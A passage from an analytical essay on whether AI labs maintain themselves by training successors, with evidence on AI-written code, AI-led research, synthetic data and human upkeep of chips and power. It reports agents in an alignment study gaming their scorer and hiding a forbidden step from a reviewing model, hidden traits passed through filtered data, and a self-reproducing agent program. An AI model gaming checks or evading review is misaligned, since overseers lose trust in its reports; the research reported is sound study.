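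A lab that retires a model stops running it for users and staff. The file may stay in storage, but it no longer does anything for the lab. Another model takes over the work, and the cluster, training code, data pipeline, graders, contracts and staff all remain in place. The retired model, which one might have expected to be the parent, is therefore nearly the only part that doesn't continue.

The thing maintained could be the line of models, the codebase or the company. These usually continue together, but one could end without the others. If a company stops training models and licenses a competitor's model to maintain its code, the line ends but the codebase and the company continue. If instead the company fails and a buyer takes over its weights, code and machines, the line and the codebase may continue almost unchanged after the company is gone.

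The line of models is the weakest candidate for a self-maintaining system. Earlier models help to make later ones, but later models don't help to maintain retired models, so dependence among individual models runs in only one direction. The codebase is maintained, but it is one constraint among others and needs chips and something that can write code. The company's legal form doesn't matter, because mutual dependence determines the boundary of a closed system. The remaining candidate is the set of constraints around the code path. A new model replaces a part of this set, as a new enzyme does in a cell.

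Training a successor seems most defensibly described as upkeep of the lab, rather than as the model maintaining itself or having offspring. That upkeep may not be *self*-maintenance, and for the system of lab and machines without its staff, the result of the removal test was mostly negative. For now, people do most of the work of training a successor, with help from models.

### The dispute over lineages

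We can treat each new model as a replacement part only if we regard "the model in service" as a single part that successive models fill. The philosophers Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez have criticised a very similar step in biology. Mossio and Saborido quote their objection at length and reply to it in *Functions, organization and etiology* (2016).

Artiga and Martínez use donkey semen as their example. They argue that the encompassing system is just a lineage of donkeys, a succession of animals in time. Semen can help maintain a lineage only in the sense that earlier semen helped earlier donkeys to reproduce, which is why there is semen now. But then its function depends on the past, as it does in the selected-effects account that the organizational account was supposed to improve on. They add that the organizational account must treat the semen of donkeys from different generations as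 numerically the same semen, which they find "outlandish".

Mossio and Saborido reply that the encompassing system is not the lineage, even though both include the same animals. Closure, they say, describes what depends on what and leaves out time, because nothing runs in a circle in physical time. The heart maintains the lungs, which then maintain the heart, which later maintains the lungs again. Strictly, this is a chain, and it becomes a circle only when one identifies the later heart with the earlier one because it plays the same role in a repeating pattern. Mossio and Saborido identify semen across generations in the same way. They grant that the result may seem counterintuitive, but point out that an animal's heart also has to be identified across time like this. They see no need to settle whether the heart's stages are one object or several objects of one kind.

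An AI lab's chain can be described as a cycle just as easily. A model writes training code, the code shapes a new model, and that model writes more training code. Mossio and Saborido's reply helps the case for models in one respect. They restate the condition as an unbroken chain of dependence between constraints and a similar pattern that repeats, without any mention of material overlap. A model trained from random weights could meet this condition, though it would fail the one from 2011.

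The restated condition may be too generous. In an animal, we can identify the earlier heart with the later one without relying on the theory, since it is the same organ in the same chest. Donkeys of different generations at least share living material. Successive models may have nothing in common except the job they do, so the claim that they are one part rests entirely on how one draws the diagram. By that standard, a smith's successive hammers and anvils would also form a circle. Artiga and Martínez's objection therefore seems stronger against a line of models than against donkeys. It is weaker against the claim that the lab maintains its code path, because the cluster and the codebase provide the physical continuity that the models lack.

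### What a successor receives

A system can make successors without equipping them to renew themselves. *A Matter of Time* calls a system autonomous when it regenerates, from within, the constraints that constitute it, while taking in matter from outside. We can therefore distinguish productive capacity, which is the ability to make things, however complicated, from organizational inheritance, in which the product receives an organization that lets it renew the constraints it depends on. A robot factory may have a great deal of productive capacity, but if its robots cannot repair themselves, obtain parts or build another factory, they have not inherited the organization that produced them. A bacterium, by contrast, gives its daughter cell a membrane, ribosomes, enzymes and DNA, so the daughter can start renewing its own parts at once.

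A successor model receives weights, which carry its abilities and habits and may make it good at writing training code. But the weight file contains no training program, no data pipeline and no permission to use the cluster. The lab supplies these when it puts the model to work, and it can give them to a different model instead. In an empty data centre with nothing else installed, the weight file couldn't answer a prompt, let alone train a successor. In this respect, the productive capacity belongs to the lab, and its models inherit little of the organization that produced them.

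A new model does not inherit the means of training another model. This counts against treating the successor as offspring, but not against treating it as a replacement part, because parts generally don't inherit the means of making more parts. An enzyme cannot make another enzyme, but the cell it joins already has ribosomes, just as the lab a new model joins already has a training stack. A lab would reproduce only if it gave rise to a second lab. For example, engineers might leave with a share of the machines, a copy of the code and the knowledge of how to use them, and set up a company that could then renew its own equipment and software. This would involve material overlap as well as inheritance, and it would happen mainly through the people.

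### A program that inherits its own constructor

Software can inherit more from its predecessor than a model's weights do. *Dalek* (Xie, 2026) describes a program for AI agents based on the self-reproducing automaton that the mathematician John von Neumann presented in 1948. Von Neumann's machine contains a description of its working parts. A constructor reads the description and builds those parts. A copier then duplicates the description without interpreting it, and a controller puts the duplicate into the new machine and starts it. A cell uses its DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it before dividing. The machine's description doesn't have to describe itself, which would lead to an endless regress, because the copier supplies the new machine's description.

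Von Neumann's design also had room for a payload, which the machine carried but did not use for building or copying. In Dalek, the payload is a language model and a compiler, which checks and translates code. The model writes code for a new capability, and if the code passes the compiler's checks, it goes into the description, so that descendants inherit it. Dalek can revise its constructor, copier, controller and runtime (the software layer that enforces the machine's rules) in the same way. The current rules stay fixed during a construction, and the revised ones go into the successor. Xie presents the program's own logs, which run to a third generation, as evidence that the design works.

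At the level of software, this is a fairly complete case of organizational inheritance, because a descendant receives both new skills and the constructor it needs to build its own descendant. Xie credits improvement to the machine itself only if the machine passes on such rules. If the service that builds successors belongs to the host (the computer system on which the program runs), so does the ability to build them. By this standard, the ability to make successors belongs to the AI lab and not to the models inside it.

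Dalek still depends on many assumptions about its host, which Xie states explicitly. The host must run programs, store data reliably, and send and receive messages. It must also be able to run a descendant as a separate process, or the descendant would stop when its parent did. Von Neumann made a similar assumption when he imagined his automaton floating in a sea of ready-made parts, with energy supplied by the surroundings. In Xie's experiments, the surroundings are Python and an ordinary file system.

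The language model is also outside Dalek. Dalek contains a short program that sends text to a remote model and reads the answer. Its descendants inherit this program, but its reproductive cycle doesn't produce the weights of the remote model or of any model that replaces it. An AI lab is arranged in roughly the opposite way, since it makes new weights but keeps the machinery that makes them outside the model.

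Xie calls Dalek a closed machine, and it may be one relative to its stated host. Organizational closure in the biologists' sense would also require Dalek's products to help renew the constraints they depend on. Dalek can rebuild its software parts as long as the host keeps running, but nothing it builds repairs the computer, pays for the electricity or retrains the remote model.

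## How much of the code, research and training data AI systems now produce

The removal test checks whether each part of a lab would still get renewed if AI systems, or people, contributed nothing. AI developers do not publish results in that form, but they do publish the share of code that models wrote, the share of research that models led, and how fast models complete set tasks. These figures have risen steeply since early 2025. They cover the code path, where models do the most for their successors, and have almost no bearing on chips, power or buildings.

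### Code

Before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's code. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the lines that engineers merged into the production codebase, according to Anthropic's own count. That figure may be slightly low, because Anthropic's tools miss some of Claude's contributions and the remaining lines include code that other software generated automatically. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code.

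The share of code that a company attributes to AI depends on what it counts, and Google has described its share in two ways. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In April 2025 he put the share well above 30%, but described it as code in which people had accepted suggestions from AI. That description may or may not include code from a suggestion that an engineer accepted and then half rewrote. Both figures are old for this field, and neither is comparable with Anthropic's.

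The amount of code has grown along with the models' share of it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures quantity, not quality.

Even a perfect count of lines would not measure how much of the training code models renew, in the sense that matters for closure. Training code is in good repair if it can still train a good model on the lab's present machines. One corrected line may restore it, while ten thousand new lines may leave it no better and give the lab more to maintain. A count of lines also misses most of what people contribute. An engineer who describes what the code should do, rejects two drafts and accepts the third has not added a line, but without that engineer there might be no usable code. Models could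 therefore write 80% of the lines whether people were indispensable or optional.

Reviewing code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic because models write it faster than people can read it. Claude now does some of the reviewing too. When Anthropic studied past incidents on claude.ai, it estimated that having Claude automatically review every change would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible, all of which had got past the company's existing checks.

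Anthropic also gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These numbers depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic says they should not be read as speed-ups of real training. The comparison between models is more informative because they all had the same task. It shows a very large improvement at work where someone else sets the goal and a program can check the result.

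### Research

Research is harder to count than code, but one way to measure what models can contribute is to give them a whole project. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which a team of Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. A strong model trained this way does worse than it would if it learned from correct answers, and the aim was to close that gap. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, with computing costs of about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

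Another way is to classify the work that a lab's staff and models do together. In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype index that does this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 to AL5. At AL0, AI has no part in the work. At AL5, AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, and develops, tests and deploys a solution with nobody involved. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, which Anthropic describes as work that AI "leads".

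Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic based the index on internal work records such as Slack messages, and used its own models to do the rating. The word "leads" overstates Claude's role, because at AL4 a person still sets the task and watches over it. The share that AI leads could also rise even if people did as much work as before, because Anthropic's staff use Claude for jobs that nobody would otherwise have done.

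In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The evidence in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) comes from the company's own records, which show that by mid-August its research organisation was running coding agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this number measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

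OpenAI's data on interventions come closer to the removal test. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. This figure excludes failed tasks and those whose outcome OpenAI's automatic classifier could not determine. Agents also rely on staff for high-level planning, which accounts for only a minimal fraction of the agents' output in OpenAI's breakdown. Most of their output goes to building, troubleshooting and monitoring.

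### An outside estimate of the effect

All of these figures come from companies with an interest in how the public reads them. The best outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models and their risks. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewing staff. They asked how fast the models were improving and how much of the change was due to AI, which is more useful here than counting lines of code.

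The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges that progress on well-defined tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the estimate might be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress between 2023 and 2025, the baseline, may have been unusually slow.

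METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but stresses that this number is very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think any of them could explain why it had lasted.

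These figures allow a rough version of the first half of the removal test, for research as a whole. If the pace is 1.9 times what it was, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. The lab would still produce successors at close to the speed of 2024. On this reading, AI systems help the lab renew its models much faster, but the renewal does not depend on them. But a lab that gave up AI help while its competitors kept it would probably lose customers, so AI could be indispensable commercially before it is technically. The calculation also describes how the increase came about, which is not quite the same as what would happen if the help stopped tomorrow, when staff would have to take over a large codebase they had not written.

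METR's findings also suggest that self-reports deserve little weight. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. In a review the previous May, METR (2026) had already found that an earlier staff survey provided little information about risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

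Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind the 80%, so they have to rely on METR's judgement. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defending the redactions. He argued, perhaps rightly, that publishing what drives the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster.

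In the same statement, McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. In interviews, staff told METR's researchers that progress came mainly from people working with AI assistance, though there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay at the end of November that AI systems could not yet build a successor, but might soon. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes the essay and sharply criticises it.

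Anthropic has set an early warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August 2026 the company did not believe its models had reached this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The threshold depends only on the speed of research, so a lab could cross it while still needing people at every stage.

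### How models make training data

Models also write much of what later models learn from. For example, a model can invent problems and attempt each one many times. A program then checks the attempts, by running tests on code or comparing an arithmetic answer with the known one, and the lab trains the next model on those that pass. This works even when the first model is unreliable. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, it has about a 64% chance of producing at least one correct solution in twenty tries. A model trained on such solutions may then solve similar problems more often.

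Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the original version, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. These contain more information than the teacher's choice alone, such as which other tokens it nearly chose. A developer that can see only the teacher's text trains the student on that instead. Either way, a small student can acquire much of what a large teacher can do, at a fraction of the cost.

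Other methods replace human ratings. Developers used to pay people to compare pairs of answers, and trained the model towards the kind they preferred. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model make the judgements about harmlessness, while people still rated helpfulness. The model first criticised and rewrote its own answers using a short list of principles written by people, and was then trained on the rewritten versions. Next, a model compared pairs of answers using the same principles, and the researchers used its choices to train a second model to score answers during further training.

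Automated graders do much of the scoring in the final stages of training. A grader can be a fixed rule, such as requiring code to pass its tests, or a language model that marks answers against a rubric. The training program then strengthens whatever behaviour earned high marks. A flaw in a grader does more harm than a flaw in one training example because it affects every answer the grader marks.

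The largest labs rarely publish the proportions of their training data. Microsoft did so for Phi-4, a fairly small model from December 2024. In the *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Aneja and colleagues (2024) give this mixture for the main stage of training:

| Type of data | Share of training tokens |
|---|---|
| Text that models generated | 40% |
| Web pages that models rewrote | 15% |
| Filtered web pages | 15% |
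| Code | 20% |
| Books, papers and other acquired sources | 10% |

At least 55% of Phi-4's training tokens thus came from other models. But the developers had less generated text than they wanted to use, so they repeated it nearly fourteen times in training, and used ordinary web pages only about once. The generating models also started from passages that people had written, such as web pages, books and code, which kept the generated text varied. The share of tokens doesn't reflect this dependence on human writing, just as the share of lines of code written by AI doesn't reflect the engineer's specification.

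### What happens when models learn from models

If models could learn well only from human writing, people would have to keep supplying it, and the code path would always depend on them. Many readers thought one experiment showed that models have this limit. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles and had it generate a replacement for the whole data set. They trained the next model on the replacement, had it generate another, and repeated the process. The text got steadily worse. Given the start of a passage on medieval church architecture, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

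When models learn from text generated by earlier models, rare words disappear first. If a word makes up one in a thousand of the words in a text, a model that has learned this frequency exactly will still leave it out of about 37% of thousand-word samples (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). A second model trained only on a sample without the word cannot learn it. Each further round can lose more words, and none of the lost words can return. In the long run the models produce a narrow range of text that has little to do with the original.

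This decline happens because each generation's data replaces the data before it, whereas a sensible developer would keep the earlier data. Even in the original experiment, keeping a tenth of the human text made the decline much smaller. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacement with accumulation, in which every generation trains on the original data and everything models have generated since. Models of text, molecules and images got worse with replacement but did not collapse with accumulation.

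They also worked out why in a simple case, where the model fits a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions) to noisy data. With replacement, each generation adds the same amount of error, so after *n* generations the expected error is *n* times that of the first model. With accumulation, the newest batch at generation *i* is only 1/*i* of the data, and its noise adds only about 1/*i*² as much error. The total is then proportional to

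1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow.

A lab therefore has to keep its human text, but may not have to renew it. Training does not use the text up, and a stored collection lasts as long as somebody copies it off failing disks. But a collection that ends in 2026 does not cover the events of 2030, and generating more text will not add them. Records of what happens when models act in the world, such as test results and logs, could fill some of this gap without anybody writing anything.

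A checker can also add information that the model lacked. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a model that learned to reason without any worked solutions from people. It attempted problems with known answers, and a rule-based grader marked the results. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. People still supplied those problems, but in *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) a single model invents small programming puzzles and then tries to solve them, while a Python interpreter runs the code to determine the right answers. The model gets no reward for proposing puzzles that it always or never solves, and the most for those it solves only occasionally, so the puzzles get harder as it improves. It became better at coding and mathematics than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected examples.

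"Zero data" describes only this last stage, since the model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code before it invented its first puzzle. The method also needs a reliable way to check answers. An interpreter can check a program by running it, but no comparable tool can determine whether a research direction is worth a year of work.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

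A lab that trains a successor on generated data normally filters the data first, assuming that the new model will pick up only what the lab can see in the text. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) report an exception in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then removed anything that was not a plain list of numbers and trained a student model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

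Harmful traits passed from teacher to student in the same way. One teacher had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. Its student was also trained only on numbers, and the researchers had removed those with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave some harmful answers, including recommendations of violence.

The effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same base model, or from base models that had started with the same weights, and it generally failed to appear otherwise. Cloud and colleagues prove a result that helps to explain this. Suppose two models start from identical weights, and training then shifts the teacher slightly. If the student takes a small enough step towards matching the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, its weights will move in the teacher's direction, or at least not away from it. The numbers work by nudging a nearly identical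 set of weights towards the same place, rather than by carrying a message about owls that another reader could decode.

Hidden traits of this kind should not pass through an old model's text to a new base model trained from random weights, because the two models don't share a starting point. But developers often train several versions from one base and use one version to generate data for the next. A trait could persist across those versions even though nobody chose it and nobody could find it by reading the data. Whether to call this inheritance is a separate question, since the student receives a disposition but none of the machinery for training a model.

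### Models that correct the conduct of other models

Models can also deliberately shape how other models behave. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, assigned Claude Opus 4.8 agents to correct ten faults, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small model of two to seven billion parameters. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the outcome. The agents shared their results and built on one another's code.

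The scoring made it hard to succeed by fixing only part of a fault. For each of three to five benchmarks, the program calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the new method had closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

It then took the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, rather than the 60% an ordinary average would give. The program also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents were not allowed to train the small model on their own answers, which prevented them from passing on their own habits by distillation.

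The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also did better than the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues then compared them with ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method did better on all seven faults for which the researchers had proposed something. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. It may be more telling that the agents did no better when they started from a researcher's idea than when they chose their own direction.

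One of the experiments comes close to having a lab's models set the standards for their successors. Claude Sonnet 5 devised further training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, the resulting model scored nearly as well on alignment as the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released, though only on the ten faults in the study.

But people chose the ten faults and the benchmarks for measuring them. Models did almost everything else, including grading some of the benchmarks, and another copy of Opus 4.8 checked the agents' code for rule violations. The study monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4% in which it detected cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others built training data to imitate the benchmark or hid a forbidden step from the reviewer. The 2.4% figure does not include any cheating that the monitoring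 missed.

Chen and colleagues chose these ten faults because benchmarks for them already existed, and a benchmark that no agent had seen could expose serious mistakes in the agents' work. There would be no such benchmark for a fault that nobody has yet learned to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes many vague tasks whose results people cannot easily judge, and that agents working on them may produce convincing research with a serious mistake that neither people nor other agents would notice. If each generation of agents helps to align the next, the paper argues, a lab could end up with a misaligned successor and be confident that it had succeeded, even without deliberate sabotage or open failure.

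## What chips, power and repairs still require of people

The agents that write training code and correct other models all run on hardware that eventually breaks. Like the chip fleet, the rest of the physical chain passes the first check of the removal test, since people could keep it going without AI. Results on the second check vary more, because if people stopped working, some links would fail within days and others would last for years.

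### Running the cluster

Language models have already improved Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines across Google's data centres. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduces a coding agent of the same name. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the more promising versions go into the prompts for the next round.

For Borg, the agent looked for a better rule for choosing among machines that have room for a job. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job, even if its processors are idle. Let *c* be the fraction of a machine's free processing power that the job would take up, and *m* the fraction of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's rule gives the machine a score of

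−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and Borg prefers the machine with the highest score. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. The last two have their smallest sum when *c* and *m* are equal, so the rule also favours machines where the job would use up processors and memory at the same rate. Google tested the rule in a simulator on past workloads and then applied it everywhere. On average it recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle.

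AlphaEvolve also shortened Gemini's training. Training consists largely of multiplying very large tables of numbers, which the chips divide into smaller blocks. The agent found a better way to divide them, making that piece of code 23% faster and cutting Gemini's total training time by 1%. This is a clear case of a model reducing the time needed to train its own successor, though the saving is small. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, developers gain 1% about every three days. The saving in engineers' time may matter more, since such work used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the agent had helped find better rules for what to discard from a computer's fast memory when it fills up. This took two days, whereas people had previously needed months.

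By the removal test, AlphaEvolve is a helper. Without it, Google would have kept its old scheduling rule and got slightly less out of the same machines. If people left instead, Borg would keep assigning jobs until there was a failure it could not handle.

### Restarting a job and replacing a part

In most large training runs, every chip has to finish a step before any can start the next, so one faulty chip can stop the whole job. The training program therefore saves its state at intervals, and after a failure it restarts from the last saved copy, called a checkpoint.

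*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) is an early and unusually detailed record of such failures at Meta. The company trained its largest model on about 16,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most labs use. Over 54 days, the job stopped 466 times. Of these stops, 47 were for maintenance or deliberate changes. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and Meta attributed roughly 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. People had to do significant manual work only three times.

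Those three occasions came on average once every two and a half weeks, so without human help the run would probably have stalled within about a month. When a machine fails, software can keep the job going by dropping it, bringing in a spare and reloading the checkpoint, but the failed machine is still broken. Meta's count presumably leaves out the technicians who dealt with it later.

*Leto* (2026), a paper on a system for recovering from failures, calls a failure "hardware-operable" if training can resume on the same chips without a reset, repair or replacement, and "fatal" if it cannot. In 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures. A separate study of 256 GPUs found that restarting the training processes could fix 73%. These figures differ too much for either to be a safe guide to other clusters. The remaining failures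 don't all need a technician, because software can often reset a chip.

Failures disrupt training more as clusters grow. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a newer job at Meta, on about 32,000 GPUs, had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. With 100,000 GPUs, they expect a failure every 18 minutes, while *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of one every 30 minutes. Restarting a job of that size takes up to ten minutes, which would leave only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, for training. Salpekar and colleagues divide the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs, each with its own copy of the model, so that the other groups can keep training while one recovers. This raises the useful share of the time to 80%, but it doesn't repair the broken hardware.

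*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates between 2% and 5% a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If that share of a fleet's machines failed every month and nobody repaired any, half the fleet would be gone after 14 to 34 months. A reserve of one machine in ten would run out in two to five months. These rough estimates overstate the losses if some of the failures needed only a reset, but they also ignore shared equipment such as pumps and network switches, whose failure could stop thousands of working machines at once.

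Some faults are hard even to find, such as silent data corruption, in which a chip returns wrong numbers without reporting an error. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical faults to seven servers, in investigations that took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that it took more than eight hours of stress testing to find the machines behind a similar fault.

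ByteDance's software tries to avoid such investigations. If it cannot quickly identify the faulty machine, it removes a whole group of suspects, including healthy ones, and carries on with standby machines. A three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on useful training this way. The method depends on having spares, though, and Wan and colleagues say that a very large job never has enough of them to replace everything. Somebody also has to test the machines that the software removed and return the healthy ones to service. (People cause plenty of interruptions as well. Over three months, 17.3% of the incidents on ByteDance's platform were manual restarts, mainly to change the code or try new settings.)

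Diagnosis is probably the part of this work that models can take over soonest, since it consists of reading logs and running tests. Claude did this kind of work when it traced the crash at Anthropic in two hours. Most of the automation above, however, is ordinary software that people wrote, and some of it is old. According to *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019), repair software at Facebook in April 2018 fixed 99.7% of failures in the switches that connect each rack of servers, but only 75% of failures in core network devices, many of which ran other companies' software. Technicians investigated the failures that the software did not fix.

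Long-distance cables also need people to maintain them. *Toward Agentic Optical Networks* (2026) proposes that AI agents run fibre-optic networks, but it reports that field technicians still repair the fibre and replace failed modules.

### Robots in data centres

Meta is testing whether robots can do some of its technicians' work. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which draws on reporting by WIRED, lists the tasks: swapping network cables, restarting servers, cutting power to equipment, and reseating components (pulling them out and pushing them back in). TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* describes several machines, including a simple mechanical finger that presses power buttons.

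The trials are still small. The technology site tbreak, also citing WIRED, reports that two robots with two arms each have been practising cabling in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025, and that Meta is testing others at its campus in New Albany, Ohio. The robots are slower than technicians, have to stop to recharge, and struggle with cables on the floor. People have to open doors for them or guide them between buildings.

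In TechRadar's version of this story, a worker fears that robots could replace 80% of data-centre technicians, while in tbreak's, a worker thinks that a robot able to swap cables could take over up to 80% of some workloads. The second, narrower claim seems more likely, but both are one employee's guess about machines that do not yet work well. None of the tasks in these accounts involves finding a coolant leak, replacing a pump or repairing another robot.

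Data centres in orbit would have to run without technicians on site. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design in which robots, some remotely controlled or supervised, do the standard repairs. The computers come in standard cartridges, the radiators have replaceable panels, and each one-megawatt cluster carries a spare 100-kilowatt unit. Visiting vehicles bring heavy tools and replace worn-out robots. Several necessary parts do not exist yet, including repair machinery of proven reliability and robots that can rescue other robots. A data centre on Earth has fewer difficulties, but it is laid out for people, and an operator who wanted robots to run it would probably have to change much of the facility.

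Robots also do some of the construction. Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* reports that a robot drilled more than 90,000 holes in a pilot with a large cloud company, working up to ten times as fast as conventional methods. It reportedly saved about 80 weeks across ten building projects. These figures come from the robot's makers. Drilling is one early step, after which other trades install the racks, cable trays and cooling pipes. If all the builders stopped, existing data centres would keep working, but the lab could not expand or eventually replace them.

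### Cooling and power

AI has helped control cooling for about a decade. In 2016, Google reported that recommendations from a machine-learning system had cut the energy it used for cooling by up to 40%. By 2018, the company was letting such a system adjust the equipment directly. Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose among those that met safety limits. Operators could take back control at any time. Google reported average savings of about 30%.

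AI is a helper in cooling too, since conventional controls could do its job at a higher cost. Technicians still clean the filters, mend the leaks and replace the pumps. Without technicians, a well-built plant with backup pumps might run for months, but once cooling stops, the chips have to shut down within minutes. Even ordinary midday heat warmed the chips enough to slow Meta's Llama 3 training run by 1% to 2%.

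Power would probably fail much sooner, within days or weeks, if everyone who keeps the grid running stopped working. Grid operators continuously balance supply and demand, and other people deliver fuel, repair lines and restart generators. Data centres have batteries and generators, but the generators commonly have fuel for only a day or two. If the lab's own staff were the only people who stopped working, the electricity company would keep supplying power as long as somebody paid the bills.

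AI can help with some of the calculations. Grid operators have to decide how much each generator should produce so that the grid meets demand cheaply without overloading any line. AlphaEvolve improved a neural network for this problem, raising the share of cases in which the network found a workable solution from 14% to more than 88%. Google DeepMind presents this as a way to avoid intensive further computation, but does not say that the network runs a grid.

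Large training jobs also make the grid harder to run. When tens of thousands of GPUs pause together to save a checkpoint, a data centre's demand can change instantly by tens of megawatts, which Meta says stretches the limits of the power grid. New connections require equipment as well as planning, and in 2025 buyers of large transformers commonly waited two years or more for delivery. A model may find a way to do the same training with less electricity, but people still have to build the transformers and lay the cables.

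### Designing chips

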